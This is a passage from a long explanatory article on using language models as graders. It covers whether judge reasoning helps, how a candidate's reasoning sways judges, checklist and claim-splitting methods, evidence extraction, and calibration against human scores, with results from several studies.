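These figures also don't show whether the verdicts were right. Across the 13 judges, the more consistent ones made fewer errors on questions with known answers, but a prompt that makes one judge more consistent may not make it more accurate.

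### Judges that reason by default

Two of the judges in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, reason before they reply whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation. Forbidding the visible explanation changed their inconsistency by less than three percentage points on either set, and Gemini's inconsistency on the hard set fell slightly. This fits the expectation that a visible explanation adds little when the model has already reasoned privately. But the evidence covers only the consistency of two models from 2025, so it doesn't show whether asking current judges for reasoning makes their scores more accurate.

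More recent experiments switch the judge's private reasoning on and off, which is a different test from adding an instruction to a judge that already reasons. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which chose the better of two responses in three standard collections. Reasoning raised accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where the judge had to verify intermediate steps. On safety and general knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, while using far more tokens.

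Zhang and colleagues read individual cases to find out why. On short factual questions, the judge usually reached the same verdict in both modes. In some failures, the judge brought irrelevant considerations into its reasoning and then gave them weight. For the plastics question, this would be like marking a student down for not explaining why Plastic B stretches more, which the rubric doesn't ask for.

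Larger models can also do worse on a narrow task when they use reasoning. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT judges classified prompts as attacks or harmless. With reasoning turned on, every judge had a lower F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. But the Gemini and Claude models had only 1,024 tokens to reason with, and the GPT models ran at low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have given a different result. When Feng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its verdicts became somewhat more consistent.

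For most graders, the type of criterion is probably a better guide than any general rule to whether written reasoning will help. Reasoning helped on tasks similar to checking a student's algebra, but not on tasks similar to deciding whether an answer names evaporation.

### When the judge sees the candidate's reasoning

A judge may also read reasoning that it did not write. When the graded answer comes from a reasoning model, the designer can show the judge that model's reasoning along with its final answer. The reasoning is then part of the material to grade, and the judge may treat it as evidence or simply be persuaded by it.

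*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. The judges had to give a verdict without any reasoning of their own. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. When it also judged the answers, it accepted half of the wrong ones without seeing the reasoning and 86% after seeing it.

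Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted in the opposite way. It accepted only 8% of wrong answers, down from 29%, apparently because it found mistakes in the reasoning. But it also rejected 44% of correct answers, up from 9%. Its overall accuracy still improved from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of the answers were wrong. On a set with mostly correct answers, the same change would have lowered accuracy.

Reasoning also persuaded strong judges to accept wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, and it answered 46.4% of the factual questions correctly. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when it led to a wrong answer.

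On a set of school mathematics problems, nearly all judges agreed with the correct verdict more often after seeing the reasoning. But about 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 94% of the time. On a smaller set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9% after seeing the reasoning, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.7% to 90.0%.

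To find out what the judges responded to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the final answers unchanged. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers without these sentences, 39.2% with them at the end, and 18.4% with them at the beginning. Smooth, coherent reasoning therefore affected the verdict independently of whether the answer was correct, and disruption near the start had the largest effect.

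Judges might resist this influence better if they wrote their own analysis first. If only the final answer counts, a designer can avoid the problem by leaving the candidate's reasoning out of the prompt. This isn't possible in exams that give marks for working, because the judge has to read it.

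## Splitting the judgment into checklist questions or single claims

A designer can split the judgment into small decisions instead of asking the judge to reason freely. One way is to turn the rubric into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Another is to divide the graded text into single factual claims and have the judge check each one against a source.

Evidence extraction selects passages without dividing the rubric or the text. For the student's answer about plastics, a checklist might include the question "Does the answer suggest a specific improvement to the experiment?", and the judge would reply "yes". A claim splitter would rewrite the opening as "Plastic B stretched more than the other three plastics", and the judge would find support for this claim in the data table. An extraction step would copy "Plastic B stretched the most" and leave the judgment to a later step.

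Claim checking also measures something different from a checklist. The statement "there were four kinds of plastic" is true but earns no points. The statement "they should do a third trial" earns a point, but it is a suggestion, so a source couldn't confirm it.

### From criteria to a score in CheckEval

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist method for grading model-written text. It has four steps:

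1. People choose the criteria and break each into narrower ones. For the fluency of a summary, these include grammar, formatting, completeness and readability.
2. People write yes-or-no questions for each narrower criterion, such as whether the text spells all words correctly. GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, then filters out those that overlap, belong to another criterion or have a "yes" that doesn't mean higher quality.
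3. The judge reads the text and answers the questions, several at a time. Asking them one by one made no noticeable difference in a pilot test.
4. A program divides the number of "yes" answers by the number of questions. With 15 out of 20, the score is 0.75.

The judge never gives an overall score, so a reader can trace a low result to particular questions. People do the first step because models tended to confuse criteria, for example by putting coherence questions under fluency.

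Lee, Kim and colleagues used 12 LLM judges to compare CheckEval with G-Eval, which asks for a rating on a scale. The judges included GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, but no newer models. The table shows how well the judges agreed with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

| Judges | Summaries, G-Eval | Summaries, CheckEval | Chatbot replies, G-Eval | Chatbot replies, CheckEval |
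|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three large open models | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Three small open models | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The gains are large for summaries but modest for chatbot replies. On another chance-corrected measure, Krippendorff's alpha, the gain for replies looks much larger, from 0.06 to 0.45 across all judges. Part of the difference between the methods could come from the format, since judges agree more easily on yes-or-no answers than on a five-level scale. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this by collapsing G-Eval's ratings into two levels, which improved its agreement but left it well below CheckEval's.

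Agreement with people improved less consistently. For summaries, GPT-4o's average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. For chatbot replies, Mistral-Small's fell from 0.58 to 0.47. These tests used a single G-Eval rating instead of the weighted average in its original design, which may have put G-Eval at a disadvantage. But averaging three sampled ratings made almost no difference when Lee, Kim and colleagues tried it on the chatbot replies.

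Three people also filled in the checklist for 20 summaries. Their checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings of those summaries, and at 0.72 to 0.73 with the checklist scores of three large models. In this small sample, part of the mismatch between the models' checklist scores and the human ratings came from the checklist itself, which measures something slightly different from an overall rating even when people fill it in.

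### Do checklists make newer judges agree?

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 chatbots by their replies in 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three newer judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, graded the replies in two ways. In holistic grading, the judge read a checklist as guidance but gave one score from 1 to 10. In checklist grading, it gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each of the roughly 13 criteria per conversation.

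The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 chatbots when they used holistic scores, but to 14 when they gave separate verdicts on each criterion. Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed 35% of the criteria, mainly those that all chatbots passed or all failed, those that the two best chatbots failed and the worst passed, and those on which GPT-4.1 changed its verdict between runs. After that, the judges agreed on all 16 ranks. But the researchers chose which criteria to remove using the same judges' verdicts on the same chatbots, so 14 is the better estimate of what the checklist alone achieved.

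Filtering also increased the average gap between neighbouring chatbots by 47%, but this is mostly an arithmetic effect of removing criteria. If the chatbots had tied on every removed criterion, dropping those criteria would have widened the gaps by 54% without changing any verdict.

These results are about rankings, which average thousands of verdicts and can be stable even if many individual grades are wrong. All three judges agreed on 87.6% of the individual verdicts before filtering and 83.8% after. The study had no human grades for comparison. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria, using its own reply as one of three references, and also ranked first. If the criteria favour its style, all the judges will share that bias.

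Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared LLM judges with people. They tested eight judges, from GPT-4o down to models with 7 billion parameters, and six ways of generating a checklist. The judge answered the checklist and then gave its own overall verdict, which was not calculated from the answers. Without a checklist, the judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict.

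When the judge chose the better of two responses, using a checklist only where its repeated verdicts disagreed made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations. When the judge scored single responses from 1 to 5, which is closer to exam grading, using the checklist this way made no significant difference in any combination. The human raters' scores for single responses had correlations of only 0.35 to 0.52 with each other, so they may have been too noisy to reveal a small gain.

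Some checklist questions even moved scores away from the human ones. Furuhashi and colleagues identified these by removing questions one at a time and having Qwen2.5-7B score the responses again. When they reviewed a sample of the harmful questions, however, they considered more than 85% usable, and many matched criteria that people had written. A sensible question can therefore lower agreement with raters who didn't apply it.

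### What an official answer adds

Exam questions often have an official answer, which may matter more than a detailed breakdown of the criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers and graded all of them three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort changed a judge's average score by less than 0.01 of full marks. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores.

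Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The table shows the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of score variation that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges.

| What the judges received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less reliable and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. The effect was largest on questions the judges could check only against the official answer, and there was none on a mathematics question they could solve themselves.

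This is a weak test of splitting, though. Six of the 12 questions had a single criterion with several score levels, so there was nothing to merge when the criteria were removed. There were also no human markers, so the results show how consistent the scores were but not how accurate. Still, they suggest that a teacher with a good answer key may gain little from turning it into a checklist, apart from a clearer record of each decision. Separate criteria may have made more difference in Prosa because its conversations had no official answers.

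### Checking a text claim by claim

Claim splitting became a common way to grade factual accuracy after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it on model-written biographies. A sentence is often too large a unit for this task. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues therefore broke each biography into short statements with one piece of information each and checked them against Wikipedia. The score of a text $y$ is

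$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

Human annotators gave ChatGPT an average score of 58%. The score measures only precision, which is how much of what the text states is correct. It doesn't count omissions, so a biography that consists of one true sentence gets 100%.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version to test chatbots on legal, medical and research questions. The chatbots have to cite their sources. The judge, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, then works in four steps:

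1. It extracts claims from the reply, each with its citation.
2. It searches the web for evidence, up to five times per claim, and stops when it has enough.
3. A program fetches the full text of selected sources, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

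The score is the share of checked claims that failed, so lower is better. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 30% across the benchmark, which also includes coding questions.

Reading the full source matters because a real citation can accompany an invented detail. In one example, a chatbot correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. SAFE, an earlier claim checker, reads only the short snippets in search results and could easily miss this error.

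Fan and colleagues compared the judges with two people on about 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. Their judge agreed with the people about whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases, and SAFE did in 81.8%. The two people agreed with each other in 92.5%. Their judge's advantage over SAFE is about seven claims, which is only modest evidence that it is better.

### One sentence, three percentages

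The share of unsupported claims depends on how finely the program splits the text. In the sentence "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1906," only the last date is wrong. It should be 1911.

| Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| She was a physicist born in Warsaw. She won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1906. | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| She was a physicist. She was born in Warsaw. She won a Nobel Prize in 1903. She won a Nobel Prize in 1906. | 1 of 4 (25%) |

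The text and the mistake are the same each time, but a finer split lowers the percentage here because it separates the true details from the false one. If one clause contained several mistakes, splitting it could raise the percentage.

Such differences are common. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared how ChatGPT and human annotators split 277 sentences. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more than the annotators in 48 of those. Two percentages are therefore comparable only if the same model split both texts with the same prompt. Even then, a writer can lower the share of unsupported claims by adding trivial facts. If the sentence about Curie came with six more true claims, only 1 in 10 would be unsupported.

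Fan and colleagues check at most five randomly chosen claims per reply, which stops long replies from dominating a chatbot's average. Padding still has an effect, though, because most of the claims sampled from a reply full of trivial facts will be trivial.

### When splitting makes fact-checking worse

Splitting makes each decision simpler, but it does not always make fact-checking more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some studies found improvements and others found declines. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models, at two to four times the cost.

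One reason is that checking a claim in parts takes several decisions instead of one, so errors accumulate, as they do when an extraction step misses elements. MiniCheck's test accepted a claim only if the checker found support for every part. A checker that independently recognises each true part 95% of the time would therefore accept a true claim with four parts only 81% of the time.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found another reason: the parts often come without evidence of their own. They had Qwen3-14B judge claims as true or false and measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. On MMM-Fact, a collection where each claim has several sources, listing the parts of each claim in the prompt and repeating all the evidence after each part lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.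 The same method made no significant difference on a collection of COVID-19 claims.

For a set of Twitter rumours, human annotators had selected the passages relevant to each part of a rumour and marked that part as true, false or unverified, so Akhter and colleagues could vary the evidence and the verdicts separately. Macro-F1 was 0.564 without splitting.

| Verdicts supplied for the parts | All evidence repeated for each part | Only the matching passages |
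|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts from annotators | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-14B's own verdicts | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| No verdicts | 0.581 | 0.549 |

The clearest gain required both matching passages and correct verdicts on the parts, and those verdicts reveal much of the answer. With its own verdicts and all the evidence repeated, Qwen did far worse than without splitting, and only 28% of its "false" verdicts on parts were right. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting adds structure without making the evidence clearer, and that mistakes about the parts then distort the final verdict. With matching passages, Qwen's own verdicts did less damage, but the small gain over judging the whole claim varied too much between runs to be dependable.

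Splitting is more useful when a claim is partly true. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims with numbers, splitting helped most when parts of a claim conflicted, apparently because it led to better searches for evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the mistake of accepting a whole claim because the checker finds evidence for some of its parts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the best claim size depends on the checker, so smaller claims aren't necessarily better.

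### Lost context and double counting

A claim can become impossible to judge out of context. To understand the student's sentence "It never says how much weight they hung on each piece", the checker must know that "it" is the description of the experiment. A splitter can replace the pronoun, but some context is harder to restore. Fan and colleagues judge code as a whole because a reply may define a function and then use it, and a web search for the function alone would wrongly suggest that it doesn't exist.

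Claims can also depend on each other. If a biography mentions a film that doesn't exist and then names its director, the second claim is meaningless without the first. Min and colleagues had annotators mark such dependent claims as irrelevant, so that one invented fact didn't count as several errors.

Overlapping checklist questions can penalise the same mistake twice. CheckEval's fluency questions included one about the spelling of all words and a more specific one about proper nouns. A misspelled name fails both, which lowers the score on a 20-question list by 0.10 instead of 0.05. When people reviewed CheckEval's lists, they typically wanted to remove one or two questions per criterion, mostly because of overlap. Removing them hardly changed Mistral-Large's correlation with human ratings, but these lists had about 25 questions per criterion, and one duplicate would matter much more on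 a list of five.

### Equal weights for unequal parts

CheckEval and FActScore count every part equally, although a rubric often doesn't. Suppose an exam gives 4 points for a correct conclusion and 1 point for each of two improvements. A student who gives both improvements but the wrong conclusion earns 2 out of 6, or 33%. A checklist with one question per element gives the same student 67%. When the rubric states the points, a program can use them as weights.

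Good weights are harder to find when the rubric doesn't state them. Lee, Kim and colleagues kept equal weights for CheckEval's questions after testing weights estimated from the human scores of 20% of the summaries. The estimated weights raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.46 for Gemma2-9B, but lowered it from 0.50 to 0.48 for GPT-4o and reduced it for most other judges.

Unequal weights can also arise by accident. Prosa adds up the verdicts from all conversations before dividing, so a conversation with 20 criteria counts twice as much as one with 10. Averaging within each conversation first would prevent this, but each criterion in a short list would then count for more than one in a long list.

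A checklist score leaves out anything the checklist doesn't ask about. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, which describes a set of student projects, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade reports with five questions about their content. The example checklist had no question about citations. The resulting ranking of report-writing systems correlated at 0.669 with a reference ranking for content, but at −0.048 with one for how well citations supported the text.

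### Qualities of the whole text

Some qualities, such as organisation, depend on how the parts of a text fit together. Claim splitting can't measure organisation, because shuffling an essay's sentences could leave its list of factual claims unchanged, along with the share of those claims that a source supports.

A checklist question about organisation, such as "Does each paragraph follow from the one before?", gets the answer "no" whether the essay has one weak transition or ten. Lee, Kim and colleagues expect this problem to grow with length, because a long text may be coherent in its first half and confused in its second. They saw a similar loss of detail when poor chatbot replies were scored on whether they used the facts provided. CheckEval gave many of these replies uniformly low scores, while G-Eval's ratings distinguished them better.

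More score levels don't necessarily solve this. In Lin's experiment, essays by the six model configurations received nearly the same scores even with a rubric of 26 levels. Without human markers, we can't know whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. A designer could use a checklist for essay criteria with clear yes-or-no answers and ask for a separate rating of organisation. People would still have to check that rating against their own.

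## How extracting evidence first changes accuracy

Judges that extract evidence before scoring often agree with people better than single-step judges do. But researchers who add an extraction step usually also change other things, such as how they divide the rubric, how many times they call the model or how they convert its scores to the human scale. Any of these changes could raise agreement on its own. The most useful experiments therefore add or remove one part of the system at a time.

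### Adding quotes to trait scores

Lee and colleagues tested their two-turn method, which they call Multi Trait Specialization, on four models that are now old: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Mistral-7B and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method grades an essay in three steps:

1. ChatGPT turns the official rubric into four traits, such as organisation, and writes criteria for scoring each from 0 to 10.
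2. The judge scores each trait in a separate conversation, with one turn for quotes and comments and another for the score.
3. A program averages the four scores, moves extreme averages closer to the rest, and stretches the results to fit the official scale.

Suppose the official scale runs from 1 to 6 and the averages in a set of essays run from 4 to 8. An essay with an average of 7 is three quarters of the way from 4 to 8, so it gets 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.75, which rounds to 5. This rescaling needs no human-scored essays, but it makes each grade depend on the other essays in the set, so one essay with a very high average could lower the others' grades.

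The table shows how agreement with human scores changed as the researchers built up the method with Llama2-13b-chat. They tested it on about 1,300 school essays from a collection called ASAP, covering eight writing tasks.

| Method | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| One overall score, after a rationale | 0.205 |
| One overall score from 0 to 10, rescaled | 0.303 |
| Four trait scores in one reply, rescaled | 0.306 |
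| Four trait scores in separate conversations, rescaled | 0.492 |
| The same, with a first turn for quotes and comments | 0.560 |

The quote-extraction turn added 0.068, about a fifth of the total gain of 0.355. Separate conversations added 0.186 and rescaling added 0.098. Scoring four traits instead of one made almost no difference when the judge scored them all in one reply.

The improvement from the quote turn is probably real for this model. QWK rose on all eight tasks, by 0.012 to 0.124. If each result were a coin toss, the chance of all eight rising would be 1 in 256. However, Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

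It is also unclear whether the quotes caused it. Without the quote turn, the judge wrote an evaluation and a score in one reply. The final version added quotes, a comment on each quote and a separate turn for the score. Isolating the effect of the quotes would have required another version with the extra turn and the comments but no quotes.

Rescaling affected accuracy more than the quotes did. When the program converted the trait scores with a fixed formula instead of stretching them, the full method's QWK fell from 0.560 to 0.477. Llama's scores fell in a narrow range, so without stretching, few essays got high or low grades. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), which has very small models score one trait per call without quotes, also reports that calibration effects appear at the 0–10 trait scale.

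The step-by-step test covered only Llama2-13b-chat. For the other models, the closest comparison is between the full method and a rescaled overall score, and this comparison combines the effects of traits and quotes. On ASAP, ChatGPT did worse with the full method (0.430 against 0.455) and Mistral-7B did slightly better (0.550 against 0.522). Both improved on essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, ChatGPT from 0.463 to 0.526 and Mistral from 0.496 to 0.587. The rescaled overall score is a weak control because on some tasks the overall scores varied so little that the program's correction for extreme values gave every essay the same score, which counts as a QWK of zero.

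### An extracted record for short answers and essays

Wang and colleagues tested their staged grader, AutoSCORE, on 6,656 student texts: 4,871 short answers in science, biology and English, and 1,785 essays. The scoring call receives both the original answer and the extracted record. The baseline is single-step grading with the same model and rubric. The table shows QWK without and with the extraction step.

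| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Biology answers | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| English answers | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

QWK rose in nine of the twelve cases, including every case for English answers and essays. One English question asked how the author had organised an article about space junk. A student replied that the author organises it in parts, starting with an introduction to pull the reader in and then changing the tone. The human grader gave this answer 1, but GPT-4o gave it 0 when grading directly. With AutoSCORE, GPT-4o first recorded a method of organisation and two supporting details, and then gave 1. Recording evidence first can stop a judge from overlooking it, as this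 example illustrates, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

Extracting evidence first worked least well in biology. Llama-3.1-70B's average error on biology answers grew from 0.19 to 0.28 points, and its QWK fell from just above the customary minimum of 0.70 to below it. The biology rubric mostly requires counting key elements, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this task was too simple to benefit from an extra step, while mistakes in the extracted record could still affect the score.

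A higher QWK didn't always come with more exact matches to the human scores. On the essays, GPT-4o's QWK rose by 0.093, but its rate of exact matches fell from 28.0% to 26.9%. The paper's text describes this as a 26.9% improvement in accuracy, apparently because the new value in its table was mistaken for the gain. On biology answers, GPT-4o's QWK also rose while its rate of exact matches fell from 81.9% to 80.6%. In both cases, large errors became rarer or smaller, which affects QWK more than losing a few exact matches.

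The paper also concludes that the method helps small models most, which is mainly true in relative terms. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 74% on science answers, from 0.150 to 0.261, which is still far too low for grading. On the essays, Llama-3.1-70B had the largest absolute gain, and GPT-4o gained more than the 8B model.

Wang and colleagues treat the single-step baseline as an ablation that removes extraction, but it also removes the second call and the list of elements to look for. A single-step judge with the same list might have gained just as much. For the science question about plastics, the record contains verdicts as well as evidence, so it would also help to know how AutoSCORE performs with verdicts alone, which would resemble a short checklist.

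### AutoSCORE as a baseline on other texts

AutoSCORE did much worse when Hong and colleagues used it as a baseline for RULERS, their own checklist grader. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the same two Llama 3.1 models on four collections:

- ASAP 2.0, with 7,421 argumentative essays scored from 1 to 6.
- SummHF, with 1,038 summaries scored from 1 to 7.
- DREsS, with 1,979 essays by learners of English, scored from 3 to 15.
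- WebNLG, with 611 short texts generated from structured data, scored from 3 to 9.

AutoSCORE had a lower QWK than single-step grading in 12 of the 16 combinations of judge and collection. All four judges did worse with it on DREsS, where GPT-4o's QWK fell from 0.284 to 0.156. On ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o's QWK fell from 0.443 to 0.391, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.197 to 0.355.

Two of the 16 results may be wrong. On SummHF, both Llama judges have a QWK of 0.0419 with AutoSCORE and 0.1625 with Multi Trait Specialization. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to match to four decimal places twice, so this looks like a copying error. Without these two results, AutoSCORE still did worse than single-step grading in 10 of 14 cases.

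The implementation may also matter, because AutoSCORE needs a suitable list of elements for each rubric, and researchers who use it as a baseline may spend less effort on that list than its designers did. Still, the two papers disagree even on essays, where Wang and colleagues found gains for all three models but the later test found that AutoSCORE did worse than single-step grading in six of eight combinations. A designer therefore can't assume that extraction will make essay scoring more accurate just because it did in the original experiment.

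Multi Trait Specialization did better than single-step grading in 11 of the 16 combinations. But Hong and colleagues describe it as a method that doesn't require quotes, while the original method did. If they left out the turn that extracts quotes, these gains come from separate trait scores and rescaling, not from extracting evidence.

### How much calibration explains

RULERS had the highest QWK in 14 of the 16 combinations, often by a wide margin. It uses a fixed checklist and cited evidence, but it also calibrates its results with human-scored examples.

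For ASAP 2.0, the checklist has 20 items divided among four traits. The judge marks each item from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and a program calculates the share of possible marks for each trait:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\text{sum of the marks for trait } k}{2 \times \text{number of items for trait } k}$$

If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the share is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 6, this gives a trait score of 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

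Calibration uses 200 texts with human scores. A regression fitted to these texts predicts the human score from the trait scores and some other signals. The program then adjusts the predictions so that their distribution matches that of the human scores. For instance, if people gave the top score to 5% of the calibration texts, roughly the highest 5% of predictions get the top score. In one example, calibration turned an essay's trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 into a final score of 4, the same as the human score.

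Hong and colleagues also applied the same calibration procedure to the baselines' final scores, because the main comparison left them uncalibrated. The table shows QWK for GPT-4o-mini with 200 calibration texts.

| Collection | Single step | Single step, calibrated | AutoSCORE, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.4584 | 0.5413 | 0.4701 | 0.7077 |
| SummHF | 0.3275 | 0.3655 | 0.0658 | 0.3984 |
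| DREsS | 0.2395 | 0.3448 | 0.2436 | 0.5292 |
| WebNLG | 0.4924 | 0.5608 | 0.5651 | 0.6135 |

Calibration alone closed about a third of the gap between single-step grading and RULERS on the two essay collections, and more than half of it on SummHF and WebNLG. Calibrated AutoSCORE still scored below calibrated single-step grading on three of the four collections. With fewer human-scored texts, RULERS could lose its advantage. On SummHF, calibrated single-step grading reached 0.3618 with 50 examples and 0.3743 with 100, while RULERS reached 0.2814 and 0.3388.

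This control is useful but not quite fair, because the calibration regression received more inputs for RULERS than for the baselines. For a baseline, it received only the final score. In the worked example for RULERS, it received four trait scores, the judge's confidence and uncertainty, a signal for tied trait scores, and the essay's length. Length alone can predict human essay scores well, as it did in Rangel and Davalos's data.

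The results on ASAP 2.0 fit this explanation. The four judges' results ranged from 0.197 to 0.480 in single-step grading, but from 0.683 to 0.718 with RULERS. The narrower range could mean that the fixed checklist made the judges more alike, or that much of the final score came from a signal that doesn't depend on the judge. A regression on essay length alone, or on length and the single-step score, would show how much the checklist and the evidence add.

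### Removing evidence from RULERS

RULERS tests the effect of evidence most directly in an ablation with GPT-4o-mini. One version neither asked for quotations nor checked them, but kept the fixed checklist and the final calibration, which matches the model's scores to the distribution of human scores. Two other versions removed either the checklist or the calibration. The table shows QWK and its standard error, a measure of how much the result might vary by chance.

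| Version | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.7077 ± 0.0058 | 0.3984 ± 0.0305 | 0.5292 ± 0.0203 | 0.6135 ± 0.0294 |
| No evidence | 0.6833 ± 0.0408 | 0.3737 ± 0.0260 | 0.5088 ± 0.0218 | 0.5613 ± 0.0319 |
| No fixed checklist | 0.6766 ± 0.0453 | 0.3405 ± 0.0305 | 0.5055 ± 0.0231 | 0.5476 ± 0.0409 |
| No matching to human distribution | 0.6569 ± 0.0601 | 0.3404 ± 0.0207 | 0.4912 ± 0.0230 | 0.5040 ± 0.0189 |

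Removing the evidence lowered QWK on all four collections, but by less than either of the other changes did. On ASAP 2.0, the drop of 0.0244 is smaller than the standard error of 0.0408 for the version without evidence. The average drop over the four collections is 0.030, with a standard error of about 0.02 if the errors are independent, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or none. If both versions graded the same texts, some of the errors would cancel and the case for a benefit would be somewhat stronger.

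The full system and the version without evidence may not have graded the same essays on ASAP 2.0. The standard error is seven times larger for the version without evidence. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of essays, so a difference of this size would normally mean that this version graded about one fiftieth as many.

The ablation also doesn't test whether extracting evidence *first* helps. In the published prompt template, the judge marks all the checklist items and then supplies quotations for each trait, and in the example output each decision comes before its evidence. These models have no private reasoning, so the quotations can't have influenced the decisions they support. Asking for evidence may still make a judge more careful, just as ChatGPT's ratings improved in Chiang and Lee's experiment when it was asked to give a score and then explain it. But an extraction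 step is meant to provide a different benefit.

The evidence step improved accuracy in both ablations. The quote-extraction turn in Multi Trait Specialization added 0.068 for one old model, and evidence in RULERS added 0.02 to 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini. Both gains are much smaller than those from dividing the rubric or adjusting the scores to the human scale.

### When a running record is too generous

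An intermediate record can also push grades in one direction. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a written exam in which students chat with an AI interviewer. After each message, a second AI, hidden from the student, updates a record of which criteria the student has met and tells the interviewer what to ask next. At the end, this evaluator bases the grade on the record.

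The rubric gives full credit only for knowledge that students volunteer. For example, a student fully meets the first criterion by explaining unprompted that the Turing test involves an interrogator, a human and a machine, but only partly meets it if the interviewer first asks "who participates in the test?"

Eleven students in an AI literacy course made 41 attempts. The evaluator, GPT-5.2, graded 40 of them and gave 20 the top grade. After the course, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5 grade the same transcripts from start to finish, without the record or the original grades. It gave only two the top grade and agreed exactly with the original grade in 35% of cases.

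To check whether the two models just had different standards, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2. Its grades for the full transcripts matched Claude's exactly in 65% of cases and were within one level in 39 of 40, but they matched its own original grades only about a third of the time. The difference therefore came mainly from the grading method rather than the model. Challen and Zilles think the evaluator gave too much credit for answers that the interviewer had drawn out with detailed questions.

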